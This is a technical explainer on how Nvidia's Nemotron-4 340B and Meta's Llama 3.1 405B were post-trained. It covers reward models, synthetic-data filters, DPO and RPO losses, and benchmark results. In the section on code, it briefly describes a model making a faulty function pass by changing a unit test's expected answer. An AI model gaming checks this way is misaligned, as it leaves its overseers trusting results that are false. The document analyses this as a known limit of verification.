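Nvidia built the reward model by training the 340-billion-parameter base model as a regression model on these ratings. A weighted sum of its five outputs, one per attribute, gives the overall reward. Nvidia does not give the weights for this model. For a smaller reward model built on Meta's Llama 3 70B, Wang and colleagues used 0.65 for helpfulness, 0.8 for correctness and 0.45 for coherence, and ignored the other two attributes. They chose the weights that best separated good answers from bad ones on RewardBench, a reward-model benchmark on which they also reported their results.

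Wang and colleagues argue that a regression model's scores, unlike Bradley-Terry scores, can be compared across prompts. If they are right, Nvidia had good reason to apply one quality threshold to a whole dataset.

### How accurate the reward model is

RewardBench has 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, and a reward model is right if it gives the better answer the higher score. Nvidia's model scored 92.0% and led the public ranking when it came out. The Llama 3 70B version, trained on the same ratings, scored 88.8%, so the stronger base model added about three points.

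The reward model did much worse on a later test, *RM-Bench*. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) argued that older benchmarks often pair an answer from a strong model with one from a weak model, so a reward model can succeed by recognising the stronger model's style. For most of their test, they had GPT-4o write both answers. In mathematics and code, they drew several answers to the same problem and paired a correct one with an incorrect one. In conversation, they had GPT-4o insert a factual error into a correct answer. They also rewrote every answer in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting.

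Nvidia's reward model picked the right answer in 87.5% of the safety pairs, 71.2% of the conversation pairs, 59.8% of the mathematics pairs and 59.4% of the code pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Across all categories, its accuracy was only 56.1% when the wrong answer had the more elaborate style, although the top-ranked model did worse, at 46.6%. Liu and colleagues also plotted its correctness scores separately and found that the scores of right and wrong answers largely overlapped in mathematics and code.

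The result matters for Nvidia's pipeline because Nvidia built its most difficult preference pairs in a similar way, from several answers by one model. The reward model's 93.7% score in RewardBench's reasoning category is therefore a poor guide to how well it would separate two solutions by the same model. HelpSteer2 contains almost no programming, which may partly explain the weakness in code.

### From topics to filtered dialogues

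Nvidia needed many more prompts than people had written, so it used Mixtral 8x7B to generate them. It asked Mixtral for broad topics and then for subtopics of each, and added some topics by hand, for a total of about 3,000. Mixtral then wrote questions about each topic, as well as requests for essays, newsletters and other documents. The first questions were usually very short, so Nvidia had Mixtral rewrite them with more detail. To get questions about a given text, Nvidia gave Mixtral a web page and had it write a task based on the page.

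Mathematics and programming needed more specific topics, so Nvidia collected 17,000 mathematical keywords and 12,000 Python keywords, partly by having the generator classify the titles of Wikipedia articles. The generator then wrote problems about each keyword, without answer keys.

For instruction following, Nvidia gave synthetic prompts a requirement from IFEval's templates, such as "Your response should have three paragraphs." In some prompts the requirement applied to the whole conversation, and in others the user asked for a revision of an earlier answer.

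Nvidia also used real prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million conversations with chatbots. To compare them with the synthetic ones, Nvidia had Mixtral answer both kinds and scored the answers with the reward model. Answers to synthetic prompts got higher helpfulness scores on average, so Nvidia concluded that real prompts are harder.

The SFT data consisted largely of synthetic three-turn dialogues in which one model played both the user and the assistant. Nvidia gave the simulated user different personalities, such as one who asks complex follow-up questions and one who is critical and brief. It also removed polite phrases such as "Thank you for..." to make the user's turns more realistic. The model always chose the most probable next token, so each prompt led to a single dialogue. The reward model then scored the dialogues, and Nvidia discarded those that scored below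 a set threshold.

Nvidia does not give the threshold or the share of dialogues it removed. If it applied the same threshold to both kinds of prompt, it must have removed a larger share of the dialogues that began with real users' questions, because answers to those questions scored lower.

### Choosing between answers

For preference training, Nvidia drew answers to each prompt from several intermediate versions of its models. It also made harder pairs by sampling repeatedly from the model with the best MT-Bench score at the time. How it chose the better answer depended on the prompt. For problems from the GSM8K and MATH training sets, Nvidia compared each answer with the key, and for instruction-following prompts it ran a program that checked the requirement. It labeled correct answers as chosen and incorrect ones as rejected.

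Most prompts had no such check. In early rounds, Nvidia gave a language model both answers and had it judge which was better, then repeated the comparison with the order reversed and kept the pair only if the two judgments agreed. Later it ranked the answers by reward-model score instead. The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* justifies the change with results from Chat-Hard, the RewardBench category in which the two answers are hardest to tell apart. The reward model picked the better answer in 87% of cases and the language-model judge in 54%, only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing.

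The 33-point gap is limited evidence about language-model judges in general, because Nvidia's judge, which it does not name, was weak. In the same category, two versions of GPT-4 Turbo scored 74% and 75%, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 80.6%. The reward model still scored higher than Gemini, but by less than seven points. Nvidia could not simply switch to those judges, because the companies that sell such models generally forbid customers to use their output to develop a competing model.

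A reward model also takes less compute when there are many answers to compare. A judge needs 56 runs to compare every pair among eight answers in both orders, while a reward model scores each answer once. The scores give the size of the difference between answers as well as their order, and Nvidia used the size of the difference in RPO.

### A weaker teacher and a stronger student

Nvidia began alignment before pre-training had finished. In the first round, it used Mixtral 8x7B to generate dialogues and preference data, then aligned an unfinished checkpoint of the 340-billion-parameter model on them. The aligned model outperformed Mixtral, and in the next round Nvidia used it to generate the data for training a later checkpoint. Nvidia calls this iterative weak-to-strong alignment, after earlier experiments in which OpenAI trained a strong model on a weaker model's labels. "Weak" and "strong"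 refer here to benchmark results, not model size.

Nvidia concludes from this that the teacher "does not impose a ceiling on the student model". The first round does show that a student can surpass the teacher whose answers it imitates, presumably because fine-tuning mainly shows the student how to use what it learned in pre-training. But the unfinished checkpoint was already better than Mixtral's base model before any alignment, so the student's advantage came from pre-training.

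In the second round, the teacher and the student were versions of the same model, which should make it the more interesting test, but the student had also had more pre-training. Nvidia attributes the improvement to both better data and better base models, and says that each helps when the other stays the same. To show this, it would have to train both checkpoints on both datasets and compare the four results. It publishes no scores for the intermediate models, so outsiders cannot tell how much the new data contributed.

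It also doesn't give scores for Mixtral 8x7B, so the nearest comparison is with Mixtral 8x22B, a larger model from the same family. The finished Nemotron-4 340B was clearly ahead of Mixtral 8x22B in conversation (54.2% against 36.4% on Arena-Hard) and instruction following (79.9% against 61.7% on IFEval). It had no clear lead in programming, scoring 73.2% against 76.2% on HumanEval and 75.4% against 73.8% on MBPP, another set of short Python tasks.

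The data also contained information that the teacher did not have. Answer keys and programs determined which response was preferred in some pairs, and the reward model was trained on human ratings. If something more reliable than the teacher selects the teacher's best answers, a student trained on them is not limited to the teacher's average quality. This is another reason Nvidia's claim is plausible, although the published results do not separate the effect of selection from that of the base model.

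### Code first, then everything else

Nvidia split supervised fine-tuning into two stages because mixing all tasks caused conflicts. It noticed the problem most in programming, where no choice of proportions made the model good at every kind of coding task. (Nemotron 3 Ultra, Nvidia's 2026 successor, has a separate teacher for each task category.)

In the first stage, the model trained only on code. To produce this data, Nvidia developed Genetic Instruct, a method that imitates evolution. It starts with a small pool of good programming tasks. A language model writes new tasks modelled on these or alters existing ones, and adds solutions. A language model then checks whether each task and its solution are correct and of good quality. Those that pass are added to the pool and used to generate more tasks, until the pool is large enough. After removing duplicates and filtering, Nvidia had about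 800,000 examples.

A language model other than Nemotron-4-340B-Reward assessed the code, so four fifths of the SFT examples came through a different filter. The score threshold for dialogues applied to at most the remaining 200,000. Using a different model for code was probably sensible, given the reward model's results on code in RM-Bench.

Those 200,000 examples made up the second stage, general SFT. Besides the dialogues, they included scientific problems, questions about documents and tables, conversations in which the user strays from the topic, and requests the model cannot fulfil, such as ordering a pizza, paired with a refusal. Nvidia added 2% of the code examples from the first stage so that the model would not forget how to program. The company says two stages gave better results than one on all tasks, but publishes no scores for a single-stage version.

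### From DPO to reward-aware preference optimization

Preference training began with DPO, which showed the weakness described earlier. The chosen and rejected answers both became less probable while the gap between them grew. Long training also tended to improve one benchmark, such as MT-Bench, while making another worse. Nvidia added a small SFT loss on the chosen answers to keep them probable. Because the model would now imitate these answers directly, Nvidia used the reward model to keep only pairs whose chosen answer was good in itself, unless an answer key or program had already confirmed it. The filter left 160,000 pairs.

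RPO addresses DPO's other weakness, which is that DPO ignores how much better the chosen answer is than the rejected one. Nvidia observed that this makes the model "unlearn" rejected answers that were only slightly worse.

As in the derivation of DPO, the policy implies a reward for each answer. The gap between its rewards for the two answers is

a = β · log( π(chosen) / π₀(chosen) ) − β · log( π(rejected) / π₀(rejected) )

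The reward model gives its own gap for the same pair,

b = η · ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) )

where r is the reward model's score and η is a scaling factor that Nvidia set to 1. DPO makes a as large as possible. RPO tries to make a equal to b. To measure how far apart they are, Nvidia turned each gap into a probability with the Bradley-Terry formula. The policy's gap implies that the chosen answer is better with probability σ(a), and the reward model's gap implies σ(b). The loss is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two:

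loss = σ(b) · log( σ(b) / σ(a) ) + (1 − σ(b)) · log( (1 − σ(b)) / (1 − σ(a)) )

It is zero when a equals b and positive otherwise. Its derivative with respect to a is σ(a) − σ(b), so each training step widens the policy's gap in proportion to σ(b) − σ(a). For DPO, the corresponding expression is 1 − σ(a). The two are identical if σ(b) is 1, which requires an infinite reward gap. Nvidia's follow-up study, *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), therefore treats DPO as the special case of RPO in which every chosen answer is infinitely better than the rejected one.

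The table shows how strongly training pushes the policy's gap between the chosen and rejected answers at different stages, for two example pairs. The reward model scores the chosen answer 0.2 higher than the rejected one in the first pair and 3 higher in the second. Positive values mean the gap is pushed wider, and negative values mean it is pushed narrower.

| Policy's gap a | DPO, either pair | RPO, reward gap 0.2 | RPO, reward gap 3 |
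|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | +0.50 | +0.05 | +0.45 |
| 0.2 | +0.45 | 0 | +0.40 |
| 1 | +0.27 | −0.18 | +0.22 |
| 3 | +0.05 | −0.40 | 0 |

DPO treats the two pairs alike, and its gradient never quite reaches zero. RPO's initial gradient is almost as large as DPO's on the clear-cut pair, but only a tenth as large on the close one. If β is 0.1, training on the close pair stops once the log-probability of the chosen answer has gained 2 on that of the rejected one, while training on the clear-cut pair continues until the gain is 30. If training on other examples pushes the gain past its target, RPO reduces it.

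This also limits the damage from wrong labels if the reward model is wrong only by a small margin. When it scores a bad answer much higher than a good one, RPO favors the bad answer nearly as strongly as DPO would. For pairs from GSM8K and MATH, the answer key decides which answer is chosen, but the formula still takes the size of the gap from the reward model. If the reward model scores the wrong solution higher, b is negative, and RPO makes the wrong solution relatively more probable. Nvidia does not say how it dealt with such pairs.

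Nvidia ran three rounds of RPO on 300,000 pairs, starting from the DPO model. Each round used the previous round's model as both its starting point and its reference model, so the policy could move further from the original than a single round would have allowed.

It is doubtful that the new loss, RPO, is better than DPO. Sun and colleagues compared the two on Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, using Nemotron-4-340B-Reward both to label the pairs and to score the results. On AlpacaEval's prompts, the 70-billion-parameter model beat its starting version 82.2% of the time when trained with DPO and 80.9% when trained with RPO. For the smaller model, the figures were 71.6% and 72.8%. They concluded that the two losses perform similarly when well tuned. The experiment could not show any benefit from handling doubtful labels more gently, because the reward model's scores were treated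 as the truth and so no label was wrong. But some of the rejected answers were good, so RPO should have had an advantage if "unlearning" good answers does much harm.

Repeating the training helped more than changing the loss. The 70-billion-parameter model kept improving over three rounds of RPO, whether it trained on pairs that Sun and colleagues regenerated before each round and then kept fixed, or on answers that it wrote during training. After three rounds with the second method, it beat the starting model 93.8% of the time. Because the same reward model provided the training signal and judged the results, these figures reflect how highly it scored the trained model's answers and may overstate the gain in quality.

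### Scores after each stage

The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* gives the following scores for the model after each training stage. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge across many subjects, and the previous section describes the other benchmarks. The IFEval column shows the share of prompts on which the model met every constraint.

| After | GSM8K | HumanEval | MMLU | MT-Bench | IFEval |
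|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code SFT | 77.6 | 70.7 | 72.2 | 6.79 | 46.4 |
| General SFT | 87.9 | 66.5 | 78.3 | 7.99 | 61.4 |
| DPO | 88.5 | 67.1 | 78.4 | 7.90 | 61.7 |
| RPO, round 1 | 91.1 | 70.7 | 78.5 | 8.21 | 78.2 |
| RPO, round 2 | 91.8 | 68.3 | 78.6 | 8.31 | 79.9 |
| RPO, round 3 | 92.3 | 73.2 | 78.7 | 8.22 | 79.9 |

Code SFT raised the HumanEval score from the base model's 57.3% to 70.7%. General SFT then improved all the other scores, with GSM8K rising from 77.6% to 87.9%, but HumanEval fell to 66.5% even though 2% of the mixture was code. The fall is consistent with general training displacing some programming skill, but as noted earlier, a drop of this size may be due to chance.

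DPO changed very little. It moved no score in the table by more than 0.6 points on the percentage scales, and MT-Bench dropped slightly.

All five scores rose in the first round of RPO and were higher after three rounds than before the first. Nvidia says that RPO "boosts all metrics uniformly", but the gains varied widely in size. IFEval rose by 18.2 points, HumanEval by 6.1, GSM8K by 3.8 and MMLU by 0.3. Only the gains on IFEval and GSM8K are clearly larger than chance. Later rounds were less consistent. HumanEval fell in the second round and rose in the third. In the third round, MT-Bench fell and IFEval did not change. Sun and colleagues found that MT-Bench scores fluctuated so much while they trained their 8-billion-parameter model that they could learn almost nothing from them, so the small MT-Bench changes here deserve little weight.

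The two clear gains came in categories where the reward model mattered least. Nvidia drew on GSM8K's training set and IFEval's templates for its preference data, and used answer keys and programs to identify the correct answers. IFBench, which tests unfamiliar requirements, did not yet exist. The gains therefore reflect direct training on the kinds of task tested, with checked answers. They are not evidence that training in one category helped another, or that the reward model selected good data.

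The earlier rows do not show transfer either. Nvidia gives no GSM8K score for the base model, so they cannot show whether training on code alone made the model better at mathematics. General SFT included mathematical problems, which are a more direct explanation than transfer for the ten-point rise in that stage.

The table also doesn't show how much the RPO loss contributed. Between the DPO row and the next, Nvidia changed the loss, nearly doubled the number of pairs, reduced the weight of the additional SFT loss and relaxed the quality filter on the chosen answers. Any of these could account for part of the jump on IFEval. Nvidia describes no other change in filter strength, and the scores rose after this one. Because so much else changed at once, the rise doesn't prove that a looser filter is better, but it also doesn't support the view that a stricter one is.

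### No run without the filter

Nvidia reports no run in which it trained the 340-billion-parameter model on unfiltered dialogues, and no comparison of different thresholds. It compares the reward model with the earlier judge used to rank pairs only by their accuracy on RewardBench. How much the filter improved the finished model is therefore unknown.

The closest substitute comes from Wang and colleagues, who used the smaller reward model to align Llama 3 70B. They first ran SFT on 100,000 conversations, most of them synthetic, and then DPO on pairs ranked by the human ratings in HelpSteer2. Next, they sampled ten answers to each of 20,000 prompts, scored them with the reward model, and ran DPO again with the highest-scoring answer as chosen and the lowest-scoring as rejected.

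| Llama 3 70B after | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 7.96 | 32.9% | 39.6% |
| DPO on human-rated pairs | 8.04 | 30.7% | 41.8% |
| DPO on pairs ranked by the reward model | 8.09 | 29.2% | 42.5% |

Training on the pairs ranked by the reward model raised the score on MT-Bench by 0.05 points and on Arena-Hard by 0.7, and lowered it on AlpacaEval by 1.5. All three changes are within the margin of error. Because this was further training on new pairs, it tests whether the reward model's rankings are useful, not whether a threshold on SFT data is.

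The reward model made a larger difference when the original data was uneven. Wang and colleagues also trained the model on Open Assistant, a set of volunteer-written conversations of widely varying quality. Plain SFT gave 6.75 on MT-Bench and 9.8% on Arena-Hard. They then labelled every answer with the reward model's scores and trained the model to write answers matching given scores, so that a user could ask for high ones. This raised the results to 7.44 and 19.2%. The same method applied to the better, mostly synthetic conversations raised MT-Bench from 7.96 to 8.17 and left Arena-Hard unchanged at about 39%. A reward model seems to help most when the data contains many poor answers. The dialogues for Nemotron-4 340B came from fairly strong models, so filtering them may have helped little, though nobody has tested this at 340 billion parameters.

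### What human annotators thought of the result

Trained annotators compared the finished model with GPT-4 Turbo for Nvidia on 136 prompts in ten categories. They saw the models' answers in no fixed order and rated each for helpfulness and truthfulness, and Nvidia converted the ratings into wins, ties and losses. Nemotron-4 340B won 28.2% of the comparisons, tied 46.6% and lost 25.2%, which corresponds to 115 wins, 190 ties and 103 losses in 408 judgements, or three per prompt. A lead of 12 wins could easily be due to chance, so the annotators found the two models about equally good.

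Nemotron-4 340B scored less well with automatic judges. On AlpacaEval, which uses GPT-4 Turbo as both the baseline and the judge, it had a length-corrected win rate of 41.5%, though the judge may have given higher scores to answers that resembled its own.

Nvidia reports good results in multi-turn conversations and weaker ones in extracting information and rewriting text. But there were only 16 multi-turn prompts, eight for extraction and 11 for rewriting, too few for a reliable comparison. None of the ten categories was mathematics or programming, and Nvidia did not ask the annotators to rate the model from any earlier stage, so they could not confirm the gains in the stage table.

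They also judged 79.4% of Nemotron-4 340B's answers to be about the right length and 20.1% too long, compared with 74.0% and 25.7% for GPT-4 Turbo. This is at least consistent with Nvidia's reason for rating verbosity separately, to prevent the reward model from rewarding length for its own sake.

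## Llama 3.1 405B: a different filter for each task category

In July 2024, a month after Nvidia released Nemotron-4 340B, Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model with 405 billion parameters. The family also includes models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The Allen Institute for AI later built Tülu 3 405B on the base version of the largest model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on the family, explains that the two smaller models could learn from text the 405B model wrote, but the 405B model had no stronger model to learn from. Meta trained it largely on its own answers and those of its sister models, and chose the filter for those answers according to the task.

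### Six rounds of one loop

Meta ran the same loop six times. Each round began with human annotators, who talked with Meta's models and saw two answers to each prompt, from two different models. They picked the better answer and rated it significantly better, better, slightly better or marginally better. They could also edit the answer they chose, so some prompts had three ranked answers. Meta discarded the pairs in the two weakest grades. Its reward model for Llama 2 had agreed with annotators little more often than chance on the closest pairs, so these labels probably carried little information.

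Meta then trains a reward model on all the comparisons collected so far. For each of the annotators' prompts, Meta generates 10 to 30 answers with the best available model and uses the reward model to select one. The selected answers, other synthetic data and a small amount of human-written material are used for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) of the pre-trained model. The last step is DPO, mostly on the newest human comparisons. Because people label most of Meta's preference pairs, its reward model has a narrower role than Nvidia's, which also ranked most of the answers for preference training.

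Like Nvidia, Meta added a small SFT loss on the chosen answers during DPO to keep them probable. It also left formatting tokens out of the DPO loss. Both answers in a pair contain these tokens, so the loss would push their probability up and down at once, and Meta suspected that this made the model repeat itself or stop abruptly. Meta had used proximal policy optimization (PPO) in the last stage of training Llama 2 and tried it again here, but found that DPO needed less compute and worked better, especially on IFEval. Meta gives no figures for this comparison.

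Lambert suggests in his newsletter Interconnects that developers work in rounds mostly for practical reasons. Annotation companies deliver data in batches, and several small training runs are less risky than one large run at the end. Meta also expected each round's model to write better data for the next, and it made the annotators' prompts harder as the model improved. Meta published no scores for the individual rounds, so how much the later rounds helped is unknown.

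The human comparisons and the SFT data had quite different compositions.

| Category | Human comparisons | SFT examples |
|---|---|---|
| General English | 82.0% | 52.7% |
| Code | 6.9% | 14.9% |
| Reasoning and tools | 5.9% | 21.2% |
| Exam-like questions | not listed | 8.1% |
| Multilingual | 5.2% | 3.0% |
| Long documents | not listed | 0.1% |

Code, reasoning and tools make up 36% of the SFT examples but 13% of the comparisons, so the reward model learned mainly from general conversation. Meta had other ways to check answers in mathematics and code.

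For general English, Meta counted an example as high quality if its reward-model score was in the top quarter or if a Llama model gave it full marks for accuracy, instruction following and tone. The two scores often disagreed, and Meta accepted either one because this found the most good examples in an internal test. The rule also let in examples that either scorer had overrated. Meta then grouped similar dialogues, ranked those in each group by quality multiplied by difficulty, and went down each list, dropping any dialogue too similar to one it had already kept. A hard example was therefore more likely to be kept than an easy one of equal quality.

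### Mathematics: checking the steps

For mathematics, Llama 3 generated several step-by-step solutions to each problem, and Meta kept those that reached the correct final answer. This check takes the least computation, but bad reasoning can still produce a correct answer. For example, cancelling the sixes in 16/64 is invalid but gives the correct answer, 1/4. *AlphaMath Almost Zero* (2024), which also used search to generate solutions, reports the same problem with solutions that contain program code. Agreement between the code's output and the stated answer was sometimes a poor guide to quality, and in one example the code failed at every step.

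Meta therefore trained two more kinds of reward model to remove solutions with invalid intermediate steps. An outcome reward model judges a solution by its result, while a stepwise reward model scores each step. Meta also had Llama 3 check whether each solution was valid, and ran any Python code in the solutions to catch errors. Meta does not say how accurate the two reward models were or how many solutions each check removed.

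On the hardest problems, a model may write 30 solutions without producing a good one. For these, Meta used Monte Carlo tree search. The model writes several possible first steps, and the stepwise reward model scores them. The search then tries several second steps after each promising one, and returns to an earlier step if a line of reasoning turns out badly.

An invented example shows why this helps. Suppose a solution has ten steps, the model gets each step right 70% of the time, and any wrong step makes the solution wrong. The chance that a complete solution is right is 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%. Three attempts give an 8% chance of at least one correct solution, and 30 attempts give 58%. Now suppose the model writes three versions of each step, and a perfect scorer picks a correct one if there is one. At least one version is right 97.3% of the time, so the chance of getting all ten steps right is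 0.973¹⁰, or 76%. This requires writing 30 steps, the same number as in three complete solutions. The true advantage is smaller because a real scorer makes mistakes, and wrongly approving one step can ruin the rest of the solution.

Meta also showed Llama 3 incorrect solutions, asked it to correct them, and trained it on the corrections so that it would learn from feedback. To get more problems, Meta turned mathematical text from the pre-training data into questions and answers, and asked people for prompts on the skills where the model was weakest.

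### Code: running the program

Meta generated over 2.7 million synthetic examples for code. About a million came from a pipeline based on execution feedback, which means running the code and showing the model what went wrong.

The model first generates a programming problem based on a random snippet of real code, so that the problems vary. It then writes a solution, with comments that explain the reasoning. A parser and a linter (a program that looks for likely mistakes without running the code) check the solution, and the model writes unit tests, which are small programs that compare the solution's output with the expected result. If anything fails, the model receives the error message and tries again. Only dialogues that eventually pass every check enter the training set.

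About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first and then corrected, which Meta takes as a sign that the model learned from the feedback. However, the model made these corrections within a dialogue, after seeing the error message, so they do not show that it made fewer mistakes after training. A simple filter on first attempts would have discarded many usable problems, and probably the harder ones more often.

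The tests are the weak point because the same model writes both them and the solution, and it may change either one after a failure. Suppose a function should round 2.5 up to 3 but returns 2. If the model changes the test's expected result from 3 to 2, the faulty function passes. Meta acknowledges that the checks only approximate correctness.

Better tests can improve the trained model, at least if it is small. In *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 70,000 synthetic solutions that had passed tests written by another model. The test writer produced fairly simple tests when it saw only the problem. When it was also shown a candidate solution and asked to find gaps in the first set of tests, the trained model scored about three points higher on average across six programming benchmarks.

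Running a program shows little about the quality of an explanation or comment, so Meta used a method called backtranslation. Llama 3 explained a piece of existing code, then tried to rebuild the code from the explanation alone. It scored the result against the original, and Meta kept the highest-scoring examples. This produced about 1.2 million dialogues. Meta also had Llama 3 translate programs from common languages into rarer ones such as PHP, and checked that the translations compiled and ran.

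### What a model can learn from its own answers

Before adding execution feedback, Meta trained the 405B model on code data that the model itself had generated, and found that this "is not helpful (and can even degrade performance)". The 8B and 70B models did improve significantly when trained on data from a larger model. Meta presents execution feedback as the remedy for the 405B model, but it gives no scores for the failed experiment and does not say whether it filtered the data.

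The mathematics of SFT explains why such a result is likely. If the training answers come from a distribution q, the average loss is

loss = −Σ q(A) · log π(A)

where π(A) is the probability that the policy gives to answer A. This loss is lowest when π equals q. A small model that trains on a large model's answers moves towards a better distribution. But if q is the policy's own distribution, the loss is already at its minimum. On average the model has nothing to learn, and the random variation in a finite sample can make it worse.

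A filter changes this. If π₀ is the model before training, and the filter keeps answer A with probability f(A), the training answers follow

q(A) = π₀(A) · f(A) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Everything that the model can learn from the data now comes from f. Suppose a model solves 60% of a set of problems, and the filter keeps 95% of its correct answers and 20% of its wrong ones. Of every 100 answers, 57 correct and eight wrong ones remain, so 88% of the training answers are correct. A filter that kept both kinds equally often would leave the share at 60%.

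In *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this on a 4-billion-parameter model trained on its own solutions to programming problems. They made several training sets of 1,300 solutions and varied only the share that was correct. The model's score on new problems rose by 7.4 points when all the solutions were correct and by 3.6, just under half as much, when half were.

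A model can filter code without running it. In *Self-Verified Distillation*, Lee and Liang (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter model judge its own solutions and keep only those that passed three kinds of check by unanimous vote. Training on its unfiltered code lowered the model's scores on two versions of LiveCodeBench, whereas training on the best filtered sets raised them by 4.2 and 6.7 points. The drop after training on unfiltered code matches Meta's experience with the 405B model.

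There is also evidence that models can improve with very little filtering. In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained six models with between 4 and 30 billion parameters on code the models had generated themselves, removing only empty answers and one-line stubs. All six improved. The largest gain was from 42.4% to 55.3% on LiveCodeBench, and Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model in the Llama 3.1 family, rose from 12.7% to 16.2%.

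This does not contradict the formula, because the training answers did not follow the models' ordinary distribution. Zhang and colleagues changed the temperature and cut off unlikely tokens during sampling, in effect filtering tokens rather than answers. They argue that this removes stray errors where only one continuation is right, while keeping variety where several would work. But Lee and Liang also cut off unlikely tokens, so the cutoff alone does not explain why the two teams got opposite results. Nobody has published the same comparison for a model of Llama 3.1 405B's size.

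Meta saw a similar difference between model sizes at the end of pre-training. Adding the GSM8K and MATH training sets raised the 8B model's scores on held-out problems from the same sources by 24.0 and 6.4 points, respectively, but made almost no difference to the 405B model. Meta concluded that the large model did not need such examples to do well. Although the added data were not synthetic, the result shows that a data recipe that works on a small model may do little for a very large one.

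### A filter that was too strict

Execution feedback suits problems that Meta designed to have runnable solutions. The code in rejection-sampled answers is harder to check because it may not run on its own. For example, a user may want pseudocode or a change to two lines of a long program. Meta used earlier versions of Llama 3 to judge these answers, with up to one point for correctness and one for style, and kept only answers that scored two.

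Benchmark scores fell, and Meta found that the filter had disproportionately removed hard prompts. The table shows how this can happen, using 1,000 invented prompts, 600 easy and 400 hard, each with one answer. The judge gives full marks to 90% of the easy answers and 20% of the hard ones.

| Training set | Easy | Hard | Share of hard prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 600 | 400 | 40% |
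| Full marks only | 540 | 80 | 13% |
| Full marks, plus 200 revised hard answers | 540 | 280 | 34% |

Filtering raises the average quality of the answers, but the model then trains on a fifth as many hard problems, which are the ones it had the most to learn from. More of them can be lost if the judge gives low scores to correct solutions that are too difficult for it to evaluate.

Meta's remedy corresponds to the last row. Meta revised the answers to some of the most difficult examples until they got full marks, and reports that this balance of quality and difficulty gave the best results. It published no scores from before or after the change. Repeated revision is also risky because an answer can get full marks from the judge without becoming correct.

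Experiments on smaller models support Meta's explanation. Gureja and colleagues varied the number of tests that a solution had to pass. Requiring two tests instead of one raised the average score by three points, but requiring more lowered it again, and hard problems were the first to disappear from the data. When they set the mix of problems directly, a training set with 40% hard problems led to scores six points higher than one with 20%, even though a solution had to pass only 60% of its tests.

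In *OpenCodeReasoning*, Ahmad, Narenthiran and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia trained a 14-billion-parameter model on solutions that DeepSeek-R1 had written for contest problems.

| Solutions used for training | Number | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| All | 445,618 | 54.1% |
| Only those that passed the tests | 151,251 | 47.0% |
| Only those that failed | 151,251 | 52.3% |

The model learned more from the wrong solutions than from the right ones, apparently because the wrong ones belonged to harder problems. The benchmark had only 279 problems, so chance may account for part of the five-point difference. The full set did best, but it was also about three times as large. The solutions in this experiment and in Gureja and colleagues' came from a much stronger model than the one being trained. A failed attempt by DeepSeek-R1 may still contain good reasoning that a 14-billion-parameter model could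 not produce, but a 405B model training on its own failures has no such advantage.

Discarding good answers is not necessarily harmful. Zhou and colleagues withheld three quarters of the correct answers to every problem and filled the training set from the rest. The score on new problems changed by only 0.03 points, while letting in wrong answers instead lowered it by 1.6 points. Their filter was equally strict on every problem, so the hard ones stayed in, whereas Meta's judge was stricter on hard prompts. A developer can check whether a filter is stricter on hard prompts by comparing the difficulty of the prompts before and after filtering.

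Drawing more answers per prompt also helps, since a hard prompt is then more likely to get at least one acceptable answer. Lee and Liang found that strict checking worked best with eight candidates per question, and that it could leave too little data when there were few candidates.

### Tool use and other exceptions

Meta trained the model to use a search engine, a Python interpreter and Wolfram Alpha, a service that answers mathematical and scientific queries. It did not use rejection sampling for tool use because it saw no gain on its tool benchmarks, a result it does not explain. One possible reason is that a task with tools involves several messages, and a single score for the final answer does not show which tool call went wrong. The reward model had also seen few comparisons involving tools.

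Meta first used synthetic data to teach the model the basics of tool use, so that annotators would have less to edit. For tasks with a single tool call, it removed around 30% of the synthetic examples because the call could not run or the format was wrong. Annotators then compared two versions of each message from the model, and edited one if both had serious problems. The conversation continued from the preferred or edited version.

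For languages other than English, Meta kept rejection sampling but added a check before the reward model selected an answer. The answer had to match the language and script of the prompt, so that a Hindi question written in Latin letters did not get an answer in Devanagari. In early rounds, Meta chose the temperature at random between 0.2 and 1. In the last round it fixed the temperature at 0.6, because answers generated at high temperatures sometimes switched languages unnecessarily. For Llama 2, Touvron and colleagues had found that temperatures of 1.2 to 1.3 worked best when sampling 10 to 100 answers. Higher temperatures give the reward model a more varied set of answers to select from, but they also introduce more kinds of error that it has to filter out.

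To reduce invented facts, Meta trained Llama 3 to decline questions that it consistently answered in detail but incorrectly. To find them, Meta had the model write questions about passages from the pre-training data, answer each question several times without the passage, and then compare the answers with the passage. Choosing the best answer to these questions would not have helped, because all the answers were wrong.

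### Scores in 2024

Meta published these results in July 2024, and newer models have long since scored higher. MBPP EvalPlus consists of 378 tasks selected from MBPP, and BFCL tests whether a model calls the right function with the right inputs.

| Benchmark | Llama 3.1 405B | Nemotron-4 340B | GPT-4 (January 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 96.8 | 92.3 | 94.2 |
| MATH | 73.8 | 41.1 | 64.5 |
| HumanEval | 89.0 | 73.2 | 86.6 |
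| MBPP EvalPlus | 88.6 | 72.8 | 83.6 |
| IFEval | 88.6 | 85.1 | 84.3 |
| BFCL | 88.5 | 86.5 | 88.3 |

Nemotron-4 340B scores higher on IFEval here than in Nvidia's own table because Meta averaged strict and lenient scores. Llama 3.1 405B is clearly ahead of Nemotron-4 340B in mathematics and code, while its leads on IFEval and BFCL are within the margin of error. The large leads are in the categories where Meta checked answers against a key or by running code, but this does not show that the checks produced those leads. The models also differ in pre-training, during which Meta gave extra weight to mathematical text.

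Meta also had people compare the model with its competitors on about 7,000 prompts, 60% of them hard. They judged it roughly equal to GPT-4 overall, better in multi-turn coding and reasoning, and worse in Hindi, Spanish and Portuguese. They rated it below Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in coding and reasoning. Meta notes that tone, structure and length strongly influenced these judgements.

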